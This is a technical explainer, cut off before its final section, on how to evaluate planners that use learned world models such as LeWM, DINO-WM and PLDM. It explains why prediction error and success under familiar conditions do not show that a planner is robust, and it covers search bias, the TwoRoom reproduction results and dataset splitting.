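# How to test planners that use learned world models, and why prediction error and familiar-condition success do not show robustness

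## World models, planners and the claims made for them

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of choosing actions by predicting their results to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers mostly wrote the equations of motion or built a simulator by hand. A world model instead learns to predict from recordings, typically video frames and the actions an agent took between them. A robot's controller can use the model to compare the predicted results of many possible actions before the robot acts.

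Researchers use world models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model can help to train a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to an action. In model predictive control (MPC), the agent chooses actions by repeatedly searching through the model's predictions as it acts, and it needs no task-specific training. MPC is attractive because one model, trained once on unlabelled recordings, could serve any goal that a user can show in a picture. Researchers have to test how well this works when conditions change, and such tests are easy to get wrong.

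### The planning problem

The world model consists of two networks, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the image. The predictor uses a latent state and an action to predict the next latent state. To train the predictor, researchers encode successive frames from a recording and adjust the weights until the predictor's output for the earlier frame is close to the encoding of the later one. The remaining distance between them is the prediction error, usually a mean squared error (MSE).

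To get a system that acts, one adds a cost, which scores a predicted outcome, and a solver, which searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. World model, cost and solver together form the planner. (Authors in the field often call the solver alone the planner, a habit that makes it easy to credit one part with the work of another.)

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, and Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, set up the search in the same way. The user supplies a goal image $o_g$, and the cost is the squared distance between the latent state predicted for the end of the plan and the latent state of the goal. With $o_0$ for the current image and $H$ for the horizon, the number of steps that the solver looks ahead, the planning problem is

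$$a^*_{0:H-1} = \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2, \qquad \hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0), \quad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t), \quad z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g).$$

After the first step, the predictor takes its own output as input because there are no future images to encode, so errors accumulate as $H$ grows. MPC limits this by having the agent carry out only the first $K$ actions of the plan and take a new image, from which the solver plans again.

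The formula has no term for a block, a wall or anything else the task is about. It uses closeness in latent space as a proxy for closeness in the world, and the quality of that proxy depends on the encoder.

### One episode of Push-T

Push-T is a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block until it matches a target position and angle. The agent cannot grip the block, so the agent may have to move around to the far side before it can turn the block the other way.

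In the Push-T experiments in the stable-worldmodel paper, Maes and colleagues took each episode's start and goal frames from the same recorded trajectory, with the goal 25 environment steps after the start. The agent had 50 steps to reach the goal. The encoder first converted the start and goal images into latent states. The solver then generated action sequences, and the predictor rolled each one forward to a predicted final state. Each predictor step covered five environment steps, so a planning horizon of five predictor steps covered all 25. The solver selected a sequence whose predicted final state was close to the goal, and the agent carried out all 25 steps. If the T was still out of place, the simulator rendered a new image and the solver planned again. The 50-step limit allowed two plans, so the agent could replan once if, for example, its first push slid off the edge of the T.

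The solver in these runs is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which needs nothing from the world model except a cost for each candidate. It works like this:

1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over whole action sequences, that is, an average action for every step of the plan and a spread around it.
2. Draw a batch of sequences from the distribution (300 in these experiments).
3. Roll each sequence through the predictor and compute its cost.
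4. Keep the cheapest few, known as the elites, and discard the rest.
5. Reset the average and the spread to those of the elites, and go back to step 2.

As the elites become more similar, the spread shrinks and the search narrows to one region of possible plans. After a fixed number of rounds, the solver returns the latest average. The stable-worldmodel version never scores this final average before returning it, and an average of good plans may not be a good plan. If half the elites go round the block to the left and half to the right, their average could run straight into it. The spread has usually narrowed enough by the last round to make this unlikely, but the procedure doesn't rule it out.

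The main alternative is gradient-based search. Because the predictor is a neural network, the planner can differentiate the cost with respect to the actions and adjust them in small steps to reduce it. The gradient gives each step a direction, which random sampling lacks. But Maes and colleagues warn that gradients through many predicted steps can become unstable and leave the search in a local minimum. Zhou and colleagues tried both methods on DINO-WM and got better results from CEM.

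In TwoRoom, the other task that matters here, a point agent must reach a target position in an arena where a single door joins two rooms. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) describes the actions as two-dimensional and the dynamics as deterministic, meaning that the same action from the same place always has the same effect. The agent succeeds when it comes within 16 units of the target. The task is difficult only because of the wall between the rooms. A target just behind the wall is near in a straight line but far by any path the agent can take, so a planner that only reduces the straight-line distance will get stuck against the wall.

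### Four ways to train the model

Training an encoder and a predictor together can lead to a well-known failure called collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same latent state. The predictor then only has to output that state, so the prediction error falls to zero. But the model is useless for planning, because every state is at distance zero from every goal. DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel (LeWM) differ mainly in how they prevent collapse, while TD-MPC2 comes from a different tradition, which learns from rewards.

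The encoder in DINO-WM is DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a large and varied collection of images. Zhou and colleagues freeze it, so only the predictor learns and the encoder cannot collapse. They also keep a separate set of features for each patch of the image. When they replaced the patches with a single summary vector from a DINO encoder, success on Push-T fell from 90 to 44 percent.

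Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model) in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. It learns an encoder and a predictor together from recordings and uses several extra loss terms to prevent collapse. Some of these terms penalise latent states that vary too little or duplicate one another, and another requires the action to be recoverable from two successive states. The number of terms is slightly uncertain, because Maes and colleagues count seven in the LeWorldModel paper, while the same lead authors count five in the stable-worldmodel paper.

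LeWM also learns both networks from pixels, but it replaces that collection with one regulariser, SIGReg, which pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. This leaves one weight to tune. LeWM encodes each image as one vector of 192 numbers, using about two hundred times fewer tokens than DINO-WM, and Maes and colleagues measure planning up to 48 times faster as a result.

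TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards and long-run value as well as the next latent state, and it uses those predictions to guide its search. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) reports clear gains over earlier methods on 104 tasks in which the agent gathers new data as it trains. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on recordings with no reward signal, it reached no goals on Push-T or the three other tasks they scored by success rate. That result reflects the missing rewards at least as much as the method itself, so any ranking that puts TD-MPC2 last in a reward-free comparison should be treated with caution.

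### Three claims that need different evidence

People who praise a world model may mean that it predicts well, that a planner built on it reaches its goals under familiar conditions, or that the planner still reaches them when conditions change. These claims are easy to confuse. Zhou and colleagues introduce their planning method by saying that, since DINO-WM's predictions are "high quality", they can simply use MPC to reach the goals, but they do then test whether this works.

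Testing whether a model predicts well requires recorded trajectories that it did not train on, but no solver or live simulator. The result needs to include the prediction error and how many steps ahead the predictor ran without a new image. It also needs a baseline, because each encoder's latent space has its own scale, and an MSE of 0.1 in one model may be worse than 0.2 in another. Singh divides the error by that of a "frozen world", the prediction that nothing will move. A ratio above one means that the model predicts worse than this baseline.

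To test whether a planner succeeds under familiar conditions, someone has to run it in the environment, with starts and goals from the same kind of trajectory that supplied the training data, and count how often it reaches the goal within the step budget. Maes and colleagues report a 94 percent success rate for LeWM over 50 such episodes on Push-T. A figure like this measures the performance of the whole planner on that particular set of starts and goals, and interpreting it requires knowing how often an agent that acts at random would reach the same goals. Even with that comparison, the world model may have learned regularities peculiar to its training data, such as the colour of the background, that no longer hold when the background changes.

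The claim that a planner succeeds under changed conditions is about the difference between two success rates. Testing it requires two evaluations that use the same trained weights, the same solver and the same kind of start and goal, and differ only in the factor under study. We can learn very little from a 30 percent success rate on a red background until we know the same planner's rate on the usual white background, which is the control condition. A good result on one change also does not show that the planner can handle another. For example, a planner that tolerates a new colour may still fail when the friction changes.

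Results in the original papers suggest that planners can succeed under familiar conditions but fail much more often when conditions change. Zhou and colleagues report 90 percent success for DINO-WM on ordinary Push-T, and 34 percent on a variant with object shapes that were absent from training. The comparison is only suggestive, because they trained the model for the variant on a different set of shapes, so the test shapes were not the only difference. Sobal and colleagues kept the test the same and removed experience from the training data, which can also create a distribution shift. Their PLDM planner reached about 80 percent of goals after training on good-quality data, and about 34 percent when no training trajectory passed through the door.

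In the stable-worldmodel paper, Maes and colleagues caution that neither accurate prediction nor success close to the training distribution implies that a model's dynamics are useful for long-horizon planning or stable under intervention. This caution applies to their own models too.

### Shared tools and an outside check

To test planners under changed conditions, an evaluator needs a simulator with adjustable properties and a way to run several models in it on equal terms. Research groups had mostly written their own. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel-v1*, compared the code behind PLDM and DINO-WM and found that each group had written its own version of TwoRoom, with 81 deletions, 86 additions and 18 updates between them. (DINO-WM's version is apparently the task that its paper calls Wall.) They also found that neither version had automated tests. The edit counts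 do not show whether the differences affected success rates, but the PLDM and DINO-WM results on TwoRoom did come from different programs.

Solvers had a similar history. In the later stable-worldmodel paper, Maes and colleagues list five recent projects that each wrote their own version of CEM: TD-MPC, PLDM, DINO-WM, LeWM and V-JEPA 2, a model pretrained on video. The PLDM entry seems to conflict with Sobal and colleagues, who say they used a different solver, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), in all their PLDM experiments. MPPI is closely related to CEM and takes a weighted average of the candidates, giving the most weight to those with the best scores. Either way, because projects wrote their own solvers, a reader who sees different success rates in two papers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the world models and how much from small differences in the search.

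The open-source library stable-worldmodel, which the group described in February 2026 and at greater length in May, is their answer. It has three main parts:

- World wraps the simulated environment. It steps the simulation, records data, runs evaluations and lets the evaluator set factors of variation such as colour, size or friction.
- Policy chooses the actions. For planning, a version called MPCPolicy encodes the current observation and hands the search to a solver.
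- Solver holds the search procedures, among them CEM, MPPI and gradient descent. Each of them works with any world model that can return a cost for a batch of candidate action sequences.

Researchers train world models outside this structure, in whatever code they prefer. An evaluator can therefore swap world models without changing the environment, the solver or the episodes. Maes and colleagues report that their solvers, paired with the original world models, reproduce the published success rates for DINO-WM and PLDM.

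However, sharing code does not make the evaluations independent. The library's lead authors also built LeWM, and Yann LeCun co-authored the DINO-WM, PLDM, LeWM and stable-worldmodel papers. This overlap is a good reason to want other researchers to try to reproduce the results, though not a reason to distrust them.

Singh, an independent researcher, tested LeWM on TwoRoom in August 2026. TwoRoom was a sensible choice because LeWM looks weakest there. It reaches about 87 percent of goals, against 97 to 100 percent for the methods that Maes and colleagues compare it with. They suggest that SIGReg may be the cause, since it imposes a high-dimensional Gaussian on an environment that varies in only a few dimensions. Singh set out to check whether a simple linear readout recovers the agent's position from the latent state, whether planning reaches about 87 percent of goals, and whether the released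 configuration trains such a model within the stated budget. Singh did not aim to test changes of colour, shape or physics.

Singh reimplemented the method from the paper and the released code instead of running the original training script. Rerunning the script would have carried over every undocumented choice in it without anyone noticing. The project took four training runs at about six dollars each, and all the evaluation ran on one laptop. Singh worked alone on one task, and every result comes from a single random seed, so there is no measure of how much the results would vary with different initial weights.

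## Why low prediction error does not guarantee good plans

A solver uses a world model to rank candidate action sequences by cost. A model with large errors can rank them correctly when a model with small errors does not. Suppose an agent can go left at a true cost of 1.0 or right at a true cost of 2.0. The table compares two models of this choice.

| | Cost of left | Cost of right | Mean squared error | Resulting action |
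|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | left |
| Model that adds 5 to both | 6.0 | 7.0 | 25 | left |
| Model that errs by +0.6 and −0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.36 | right |

The constant error of 5 is harmless because it cancels when the solver compares the two costs. The errors of +0.6 and −0.6 have opposite signs, so they shift the comparison by 1.2, which is more than the true gap of 1.0. The model with these errors therefore leads to the wrong action, even though its squared error is about seventy times lower.

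Something close to this happens in trained models. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits latent error into a part that all candidate actions share and a part that differs between them. In one Push-T experiment, a change in training lowered the total error but increased the relative error in the differences between candidates. Even a shared error can change how candidates rank in a latent space, because shifting every predicted outcome by the same vector can change their squared distances to the goal by different amounts.

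### What a limit on the error would guarantee

There is a guarantee that links prediction to planning, but it needs a limit on the worst error. Write $J(a)$ for the cost that a perfect predictor would give to the action sequence $a$, and $\hat J(a)$ for the cost that the learned model gives. Suppose that no candidate's cost is wrong by more than $e$. The solver returns $\hat a$, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, while $a^*$ is the candidate with the lowest true cost. Then

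$$J(\hat a) \;\le\; \hat J(\hat a) + e \;\le\; \hat J(a^*) + e \;\le\; J(a^*) + 2e.$$

The middle inequality holds because the solver chose $\hat a$ over $a^*$, and the other two follow from the limit on the error. So the plan is at most $2e$ worse than the best candidate. In the left-or-right example, $e$ is 0.6, so the loss can be at most 1.2, and the actual loss is 1.0. The solver is therefore certain to pick the best candidate if it beats every other by more than $2e$.

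If $\varepsilon(a) = \hat J(a) - J(a)$ is the signed error, the loss is at most $\varepsilon(a^*) - \varepsilon(\hat a)$, which is no larger than the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the set. This gap is zero for the model that adds 5 to everything. Large errors therefore cause little loss if they are nearly equal.

Even when $e$ is tiny, the guarantee only compares the plan with the best candidate that the solver examined, which may be poor. $J$ is also still a distance in latent space, so a plan with a low $J$ may not reach the goal. *IMWM* (2026) tested the case where $e$ is zero by replacing the learned predictor with true rollouts in the environment, while keeping the cost and the CEM budget the same. Planning barely improved, and on one task it got worse, so even perfect prediction did not guarantee good plans. The paper attributes the remaining failures to the search,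 but limits that conclusion to the tasks, cost and budget it tested.

### Why an average over recordings is different

Researchers usually report an average error over held-out recordings, which does not give a value for $e$. A model that is exact on 9,999 recorded transitions and off by 10 on one more has a mean squared error of 0.01, but the solver may well depend on that one transition.

A recording also contains only one action for each moment. If the agent moved left at a given frame, the data doesn't show what would have happened if it had moved right, yet the solver needs predictions for hundreds of such alternatives. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes how a model can reach a low error by relying on "visual inertia", the regular way scenes in the data tend to continue, while its predictions hardly vary with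 the action. In Push-T, for example, the block stays still until the agent touches it. A model that always predicts a still block is right about the block on every frame before contact, but it can't help the solver choose a push because it predicts the same result for all of them.

The solver can also propose actions unlike any in the recordings. This may be why TD-MPC2 reached only 12 percent of goals in the Push-T experiments after training on the expert recordings. Maes and colleagues projected its latent states onto a plane and found that trajectories from its learned policy soon drifted away from the training data, while expert trajectories stayed close. They conjecture that the unfamiliar actions made the predictor inaccurate. The drift is consistent with this, but other explanations for the failure are possible.

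*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert and colleagues, 2020) named and formalised the general problem. The model is trained to predict the data accurately, but the agent needs a model that leads to good actions, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other. The paper also presented experiments in which this mismatch hurt a leading algorithm of the time. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the proposed remedies and observed that prediction accuracy often fails to correlate with the quality of actions. This literature mostly concerns agents that learn from rewards. Planners that work towards a goal image have the same problem, and their latent cost may also be misleading.

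### How search selects favourable errors

Even if a model's errors average zero over all candidate plans, the model will usually underestimate the cost of the plan that the solver returns. Suppose that 300 candidates are equally good, and that the model's errors in their costs are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The solver picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, which is the one with the most negative error because the true costs are equal. With 300 candidates, the model underestimates the cost of the chosen plan by about $2.9\sigma$ on average.

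When the candidates are equally good, the optimism costs nothing except disappointment. Now let the true costs vary too, as a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$. With $m \approx 2.9$ for 300 candidates, the winner's expected advantage over an average candidate is

$$\underbrace{m\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}_{\text{predicted}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{m\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{true}}.$$

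With perfect predictions, the selected plan's predicted and true advantages over the average plan would both be $2.9\tau$. If the errors vary as much as the true costs, the predicted advantage is $4.1\tau$ but the true advantage is only $2.0\tau$. With errors twice as large as the true spread, these become $6.4\tau$ and $1.3\tau$, so the search still helps, but most of the predicted advantage is error.

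CEM differs from the Gaussian example in ways that partly offset one another. It averages its elites, 30 out of 300 in the Push-T experiments, and the mean error of the most favourable tenth of a Gaussian sample is about 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 2.9 for the single most favourable error. But it also repeats the selection for 30 rounds. Similar action sequences tend to have similar errors, so if one round moves the search towards sequences whose predicted results are too good, the next round samples more of them. The 9,000 candidates behind one plan are therefore far from independent, and no simple formula gives the total effect. Errors are also likely to be larger in parts of the action space that the recordings never covered. A more thorough search there can make the true result worse, which cannot happen in the Gaussian example.

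An evaluator with a simulator can test directly whether the search favors plans whose costs the model underestimates. The evaluator executes the plans that the solver returns, encodes the resulting states, and compares the predicted costs with the actual ones, then does the same for randomly chosen candidates. If the model underestimates costs much more for the returned plans, the search is exploiting errors that a held-out set would not reveal.

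### How errors grow over a rollout

Most published prediction errors are one-step errors, whereas a plan depends on a whole chain of predictions. Suppose that each step adds an error of at most $\delta$, and that the predictor stretches any existing difference between two latent states by a factor of at most $L$. If $d_t$ is the distance between the predicted and the true latent state after $t$ steps, then

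$$d_{t+1} \le L\,d_t + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_H \le \delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

With $L = 1$, the error bound after $H$ steps is $H\delta$. With $L = 1.2$, it is about $7.4\delta$ after five steps and about $187\delta$ after twenty. If $L$ is below one, old errors fade and the total error stays bounded however long the rollout is. Two models with the same one-step error can therefore have very different errors after twenty steps.

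These are worst cases, and real growth can be slow. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, a follow-up to the TwoRoom reproduction, rolled a LeWM predictor forward on held-out recordings and divided its error by that of a frozen world. The ratio was 0.066 after one predictor step, 0.090 after five, 0.152 after ten and 0.189 after fifteen, which is 75 environment steps. The solver in those experiments looks only five predictor steps ahead, so compounding can hardly explain its failures. (The ratio may understate the growth somewhat, because the frozen-world error also rises as the agent moves away from its starting point. The rollouts also followed recorded actions, so they leave open how the predictor behaves on the solver's own candidates.)

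### Why latent errors have no common scale

Multiplying every latent state by 0.1 and adjusting the predictor to match reduces the MSE by a factor of 100. It also reduces the objective value of every candidate plan by the same factor, so the solver returns the same plan.

Collapse is the limit of this shrinkage, and it produces the most extreme cases of low error with bad planning. When Min and colleagues removed the regulariser from LeWM, the prediction error over five predictor steps fell by four orders of magnitude, but success also fell on every task they tested. *VPFlow* (2026) describes a similar run on a task with images of a cube, in which the latent prediction loss dropped almost to zero but the agent never reached the goal. That architecture had no explicit protection against collapse, so the result is weak evidence about PLDM or LeWM in normal use. It does rule out using latent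 MSE to rank models with different encoders or regularisers.

Dividing by the frozen-world error removes the effect of a uniform rescaling, but not every artefact. With the same weights and video clips, one of Singh's checkpoints had a validation loss of 4.60 with the normalisation layers in their evaluation setting and 0.015 in their training setting, because the stored statistics had fallen behind the changing weights. Singh repaired such checkpoints by recomputing the statistics. Even checkpoints with almost the same loss may act differently. When Singh applied the same repair to a checkpoint that hardly needed it, its loss changed by less than two percent, but 7 of 50 planning episodes had a different outcome.

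### Errors that matter to the task

Much of a model's prediction error may also come from details that are irrelevant to the goal. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small gridworld to isolate this effect. The agent has to pick up a key, open the door in a wall and reach a goal square. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter: the agent's position, the key's position, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractors, such as a colour and a randomly moving object.

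Wang and colleagues define decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE) as the error over a ten-step rollout, counting only the numbers that matter:

$$\mathrm{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right].$$

Here $s_{t,j}$ is the true value of number $j$ at step $t$, $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the predicted value, and the weights $w_j$ sum to one and are zero for the distractors. Setting all twelve weights equal gives the total error.

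They tested 55 models with one kind of planner, which tries every short action sequence and scores its final state. The Spearman correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE. This correlation compares rankings, and −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises. Two of the models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner reached the goal in 97 percent of episodes with one and 37 percent with the other. The model with the higher success rate had noise only on the distractors.

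Forty-eight of the 55 models behind these numbers are not learned. Each applies the true rules of the gridworld and adds a set amount of noise to the relevant numbers, the distractors, or both. The planner ignores the distractors by design, so noise on them cannot affect its choices. The low correlation between total error and success also depends on how much distractor noise the experimenters chose to include. Among the eight models with no distractor noise, total error ranks the models by success as well as DRPE does. The experiment therefore shows that total error can fail to rank planners, but it cannot show how often that happens with trained networks.

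The new measure, DRPE, did worse on the seven trained networks. Both DRPE and total error had a correlation of +0.43 with success, whereas a useful error measure should have a negative correlation. The network with the lowest DRPE, 0.011, had learned only the six relevant numbers. It succeeded in 4 percent of episodes because its rollouts drifted away from anything in its training data.

A low average error can hide a mistake that makes planning fail. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network on 12,000 transitions from random actions, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the network predicted 0.19 for the number that records whether the agent has the key, but the door opens only above 0.5. Every plan that led through the door was therefore predicted to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Yet the network's average error on that number was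 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data.

Using DRPE requires knowing which parts of the state matter. In the gridworld, a yes-or-no list of these parts worked as well as graded weights, but the list must be right. Adding the irrelevant colour to it weakened the correlation among the noise models from −0.98 to −0.45. When Wang and colleagues tried to learn the weights from data, around 40 percent of the weight went to distractors and DRPE became no better than total error. The list also changes with the task. In a variant where the colour shows which of two goals is safe, noise on the colour cut success from 97 to 82 percent. These requirements make DRPE harder to apply to goal-image planners, because their main attraction is that the user can change the goal at will, and their latent states don't come with labels for what each number means.

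### Three checkpoints on TwoRoom

Singh's reproduction uses the same episodes to compare LeWM's released world-model weights and two checkpoints from Singh's own training runs, one from before and one from after corrections to the data pipeline. Each success rate comes from 50 episodes.

| Checkpoint | One-step error (frozen world = 1) | Context frames | Offset 25, budget 50 | Offset 100, budget 50 | Offset 100, budget 150 |
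|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, before corrections | 0.829 | 1 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| LeWM, released weights | 0.410 | 3 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh, after corrections | 0.116 | 3 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

At a goal offset of 25 steps, success rises as error falls. At an offset of 100, the least accurate model is the best by a wide margin, so anyone who had picked a checkpoint by prediction error would have picked badly. (LeWM's paper and its released code disagree about which offset and budget to use, so neither column is simply the official one.)

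The reversal at the long offset has stronger statistical support than the orderly pattern at the short one. With a budget of 50 steps, the least accurate checkpoint reached 18 distant goals that the corrected checkpoint missed, and missed only one that the corrected checkpoint reached. It reached 23 that the released weights missed, and missed 2 that they reached. At the short offset, the corrected checkpoint's leads over the other two have p-values of about 0.06, and Singh regards neither difference as established.

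The more accurate models also left the agent farther from its goal than random actions did. After 50 steps of an offset-100 episode, the agent was on average 117 units from its goal with the corrected checkpoint and 123 with the released weights, compared with 111 with random actions and 41 with the least accurate model. With the two more accurate models, the agent was moving past the goal or away from it, which is also why tripling the step budget raised their success rates by only two and six percentage points, compared with 26 for the least accurate model.

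The reversal does not show that inaccuracy helps. Context length could explain it just as well, because the least accurate model received one frame of context and the other two received three. Singh's two runs also differed in learning rate, regulariser weight and treatment of actions. Each checkpoint comes from a single random seed.

A fourth checkpoint could help show whether context length explains the failures, but Singh's two papers describe it differently. The reproduction lists it as a three-frame model, and the follow-up lists it as a one-frame model. It reached 66 percent of goals at offset 100 with the longer budget. If the reproduction is right, a three-frame model can plan well at this distance, and context length alone does not explain the failures.

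The follow-up offers a better-supported explanation, based on the cost function. Singh compared the true distance between pairs of positions in the arena with the distance between their latent states. For the corrected checkpoint, the average latent distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to about 20.6 at 80 to 100 units, then levelled off and fell slightly beyond about 120 units. Far from the goal, the solver therefore gets almost no guidance, and the little it gets may point the wrong way. Across the four checkpoints, the agent reached more of the distant goals when latent distance tracked true distance more closely.

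The figures do not support Singh's further claim that more accurate checkpoints succeeded less often on distant goals. The corrected checkpoint is more accurate than the released weights and also reached more of these goals. The fourth checkpoint has no listed prediction error, and the other three show at most that accuracy did not predict their ranking on these goals.

Singh then replaced the cost function with a small network that estimates how many steps separate two frames, leaving the encoder and predictor unchanged. On the same 50 episodes at offset 100, the corrected checkpoint's success rate rose from 26 to 98 percent. Both runs used the same model, so prediction error was identical and differences between checkpoints could not confound the comparison. This makes the result the strongest evidence from TwoRoom that success can vary widely while prediction error stays fixed.

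Distance to the goal also affects planning outside TwoRoom. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), whose experiments included sixteen simulated manipulation tasks, reports that a world model can guide planning only when the target lies near the end of its imagined trajectory. In TwoRoom at offset 100, the imagined trajectory covers 25 steps, but the goal is 100 recorded steps away.

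### Successful and failed plans on Push-T

Maes and colleagues ran planners built on LeWM and PLDM on 256 trajectories in each of four regimes: expert trajectories from the training set, held-out expert trajectories, trajectories from a random policy, and random-policy trajectories with all factors of variation changed, including colour, shape and size. For each regime, they plotted the distribution of prediction error separately for episodes in which the plan succeeded and episodes in which it failed.

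The two distributions overlap heavily in every regime. Maes and colleagues conclude that prediction error "correlates poorly" with success, and that the main cause of failure is unfamiliar inputs rather than the size of the error.

The overlap is good evidence that, within one regime, you can't use an episode's prediction error to tell with any confidence whether the plan will work. But error and failure could still be correlated. If the errors of failed and successful episodes followed Gaussian distributions of equal width, with the mean for failures half a standard deviation higher, the two distributions would share about 80 percent of their area. A randomly picked failure would still have a higher error than a randomly picked success 64 percent of the time. Maes and colleagues support their claim with density plots and give no correlation coefficient, so readers cannot tell whether the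 association is absent or just weak.

The paper's plots also complicate the claim. For both models, prediction error rises from one regime to the next as conditions move away from training. Planners also succeed less often on random-policy trajectories than on expert ones. Across all episodes pooled together, higher error would probably go with more failures, even if the two were unrelated within each regime. A single correlation for the pooled data would mix the association within regimes with the differences between them. It would be better to report the association separately for each regime, and then the change in average error between regimes.

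The experiment also cannot show that unfamiliar inputs, rather than prediction error, cause failure, because the shift raises the error and lowers success at the same time. The shift may harm planning by making the predictor less accurate, by distorting the distances between latent states, or both. In addition, the error for a trajectory covers only one sequence of actions, while the solver compared thousands. An episode can therefore have a low error even though the model ranked the alternatives wrongly, and the plots would show it as a failure with accurate prediction.

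### When prediction error is still useful

Prediction error can help detect a broken setup. When Singh fed raw pixel values to LeWM's released weights, the one-step error was 5.1 times that of a baseline that predicts no change. With the pixel normalisation used in training, the ratio was 0.41. This showed that something was wrong with the inputs without a planning run. Similarly, the rise in error across the Push-T regimes can indicate that conditions have moved away from the training data, but it does not provide an estimate of how many goals the planner will miss.

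Prediction error is also a fair way to compare two predictors that share a frozen encoder, such as two versions of DINO-WM's predictor. Both then have the same latent scale and cost function, which leaves fewer reasons for the predictor with lower error to produce worse plans. The comparison should cover as many steps as the solver looks ahead and report error separately for rare events that a plan depends on, such as the first contact with the block.

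Prediction accuracy can matter more once the planner's cost function is sound. Singh trained a replacement cost function on encoded frames, but during planning it has to score predicted states. Switching from encoded to predicted states raised its error by 3 percent with the corrected checkpoint and by 74 percent with the less accurate released weights. Training the cost function on predicted states as well cut the 74 percent increase to 11 percent, but the planner using the released weights still reached just 34 percent of the distant goals, compared with 98 percent for the corrected checkpoint. Singh sees this as a sign that an accurate predictor becomes the best planner once the cost function is right. That goes a little too far, because Singh never ran the least accurate checkpoint with the new cost function, and it had reached 80 percent with the old one.

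In the most informative prediction test, an evaluator runs many candidate action sequences from the same start and compares the predicted order of their costs with the actual order. This requires a simulator that can return to a saved state. Min and colleagues did this with 300 candidates per start. The test takes more work than computing an MSE on held-out recordings, but it measures errors on the choices the solver has to make.

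## Sharing trajectories and fixing how they are read

Planners must learn from the same recordings to be compared fairly. A trajectory store is the dataset that holds these recordings. Researchers train world models on it, and evaluators later take start and goal frames from it. Training a goal-image planner requires only frames and actions. Evaluation requires more data, because the evaluator has to return the simulator to a recorded moment and know which conditions produced it.

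### What the store has to hold

| Content | Why an evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| Frames | The encoder takes them as input, and some become goal images |
| Every action, at full rate | Together they account for the movement between two frames |
| Full simulator state at each step | The simulator can restart from any recorded moment |
| Episode boundaries and the reason each episode ended | Clips stay within one episode, and solved episodes stay distinct from those that ran out of time |
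| Collecting policy | It determines which behaviour the model has seen |
| Factor values | They determine which colours, sizes and physics the model has seen |
| Seeds | Someone else can regenerate the episodes |
| Version | Each result belongs to one fixed set of data |
| Splits | Test episodes stay out of training |

Software records some of this automatically. *collect data*, a tutorial for the stable-worldmodel library, lists the standard columns as frames, actions, rewards, end-of-episode flags, low-dimensional state, step numbers and factor values. The list doesn't include the collecting policy or the seed, so whoever collects the data should record them separately. The layout in Hugging Face's *HDF5 Training Data Format* includes a setup record with the seed for each episode. The stable-worldmodel library writes values only for the factors the user names at collection time. If a script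 varies the friction without naming it, the dataset contains the resulting motion but not the friction values that caused it.

Version numbers matter because a dataset can grow by accident. According to stable-worldmodel's *Dataset handling*, the library's writers append by default, so running a collection script twice adds a second batch of episodes to the same dataset. The writer rejects a batch whose columns or array shapes have changed, but this check cannot detect a different policy. If the policy and seed are the same, the second batch may duplicate the first.

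Minari's *Dataset Standards*, a set of conventions for reinforcement-learning data, puts a version number at the end of each dataset's name. Hugging Face's *LeWM* page hosts copies of the four datasets behind LeWM, and its curator reports using a stricter method, SHA-256 checksums, to confirm that the copies match the originals byte for byte.

### Why splits should go by episode

World models train on short clips cut from episodes. If these clips were randomly assigned to training and validation, the validation loss would mostly measure how well the model predicts footage it has nearly seen. Singh's TwoRoom runs used about 780,000 clips from 10,000 episodes, or roughly 80 clips from an average episode of 92 frames, so successive clips start about one step apart and cover almost the same stretch of video. With a random 90/10 split, a validation clip from the middle of an episode has a 99 percent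 chance that at least one of its two immediate neighbours is in the training set.

Factors of variation make the problem worse because stable-worldmodel holds their values constant throughout an episode. Splitting by clip therefore puts nearly every colour and shape on both sides of the split.

Splitting by episode avoids both problems, provided that duplicate episodes stay on the same side of the split. The averages and spreads used to normalise actions should also come only from the training episodes, and evaluators should reuse them unchanged. If an evaluator recalculated them from random-policy data, the model would receive a different number for the same physical action. That could make the planner fail, and the failure would look like poor generalisation.

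### What shared data makes equal

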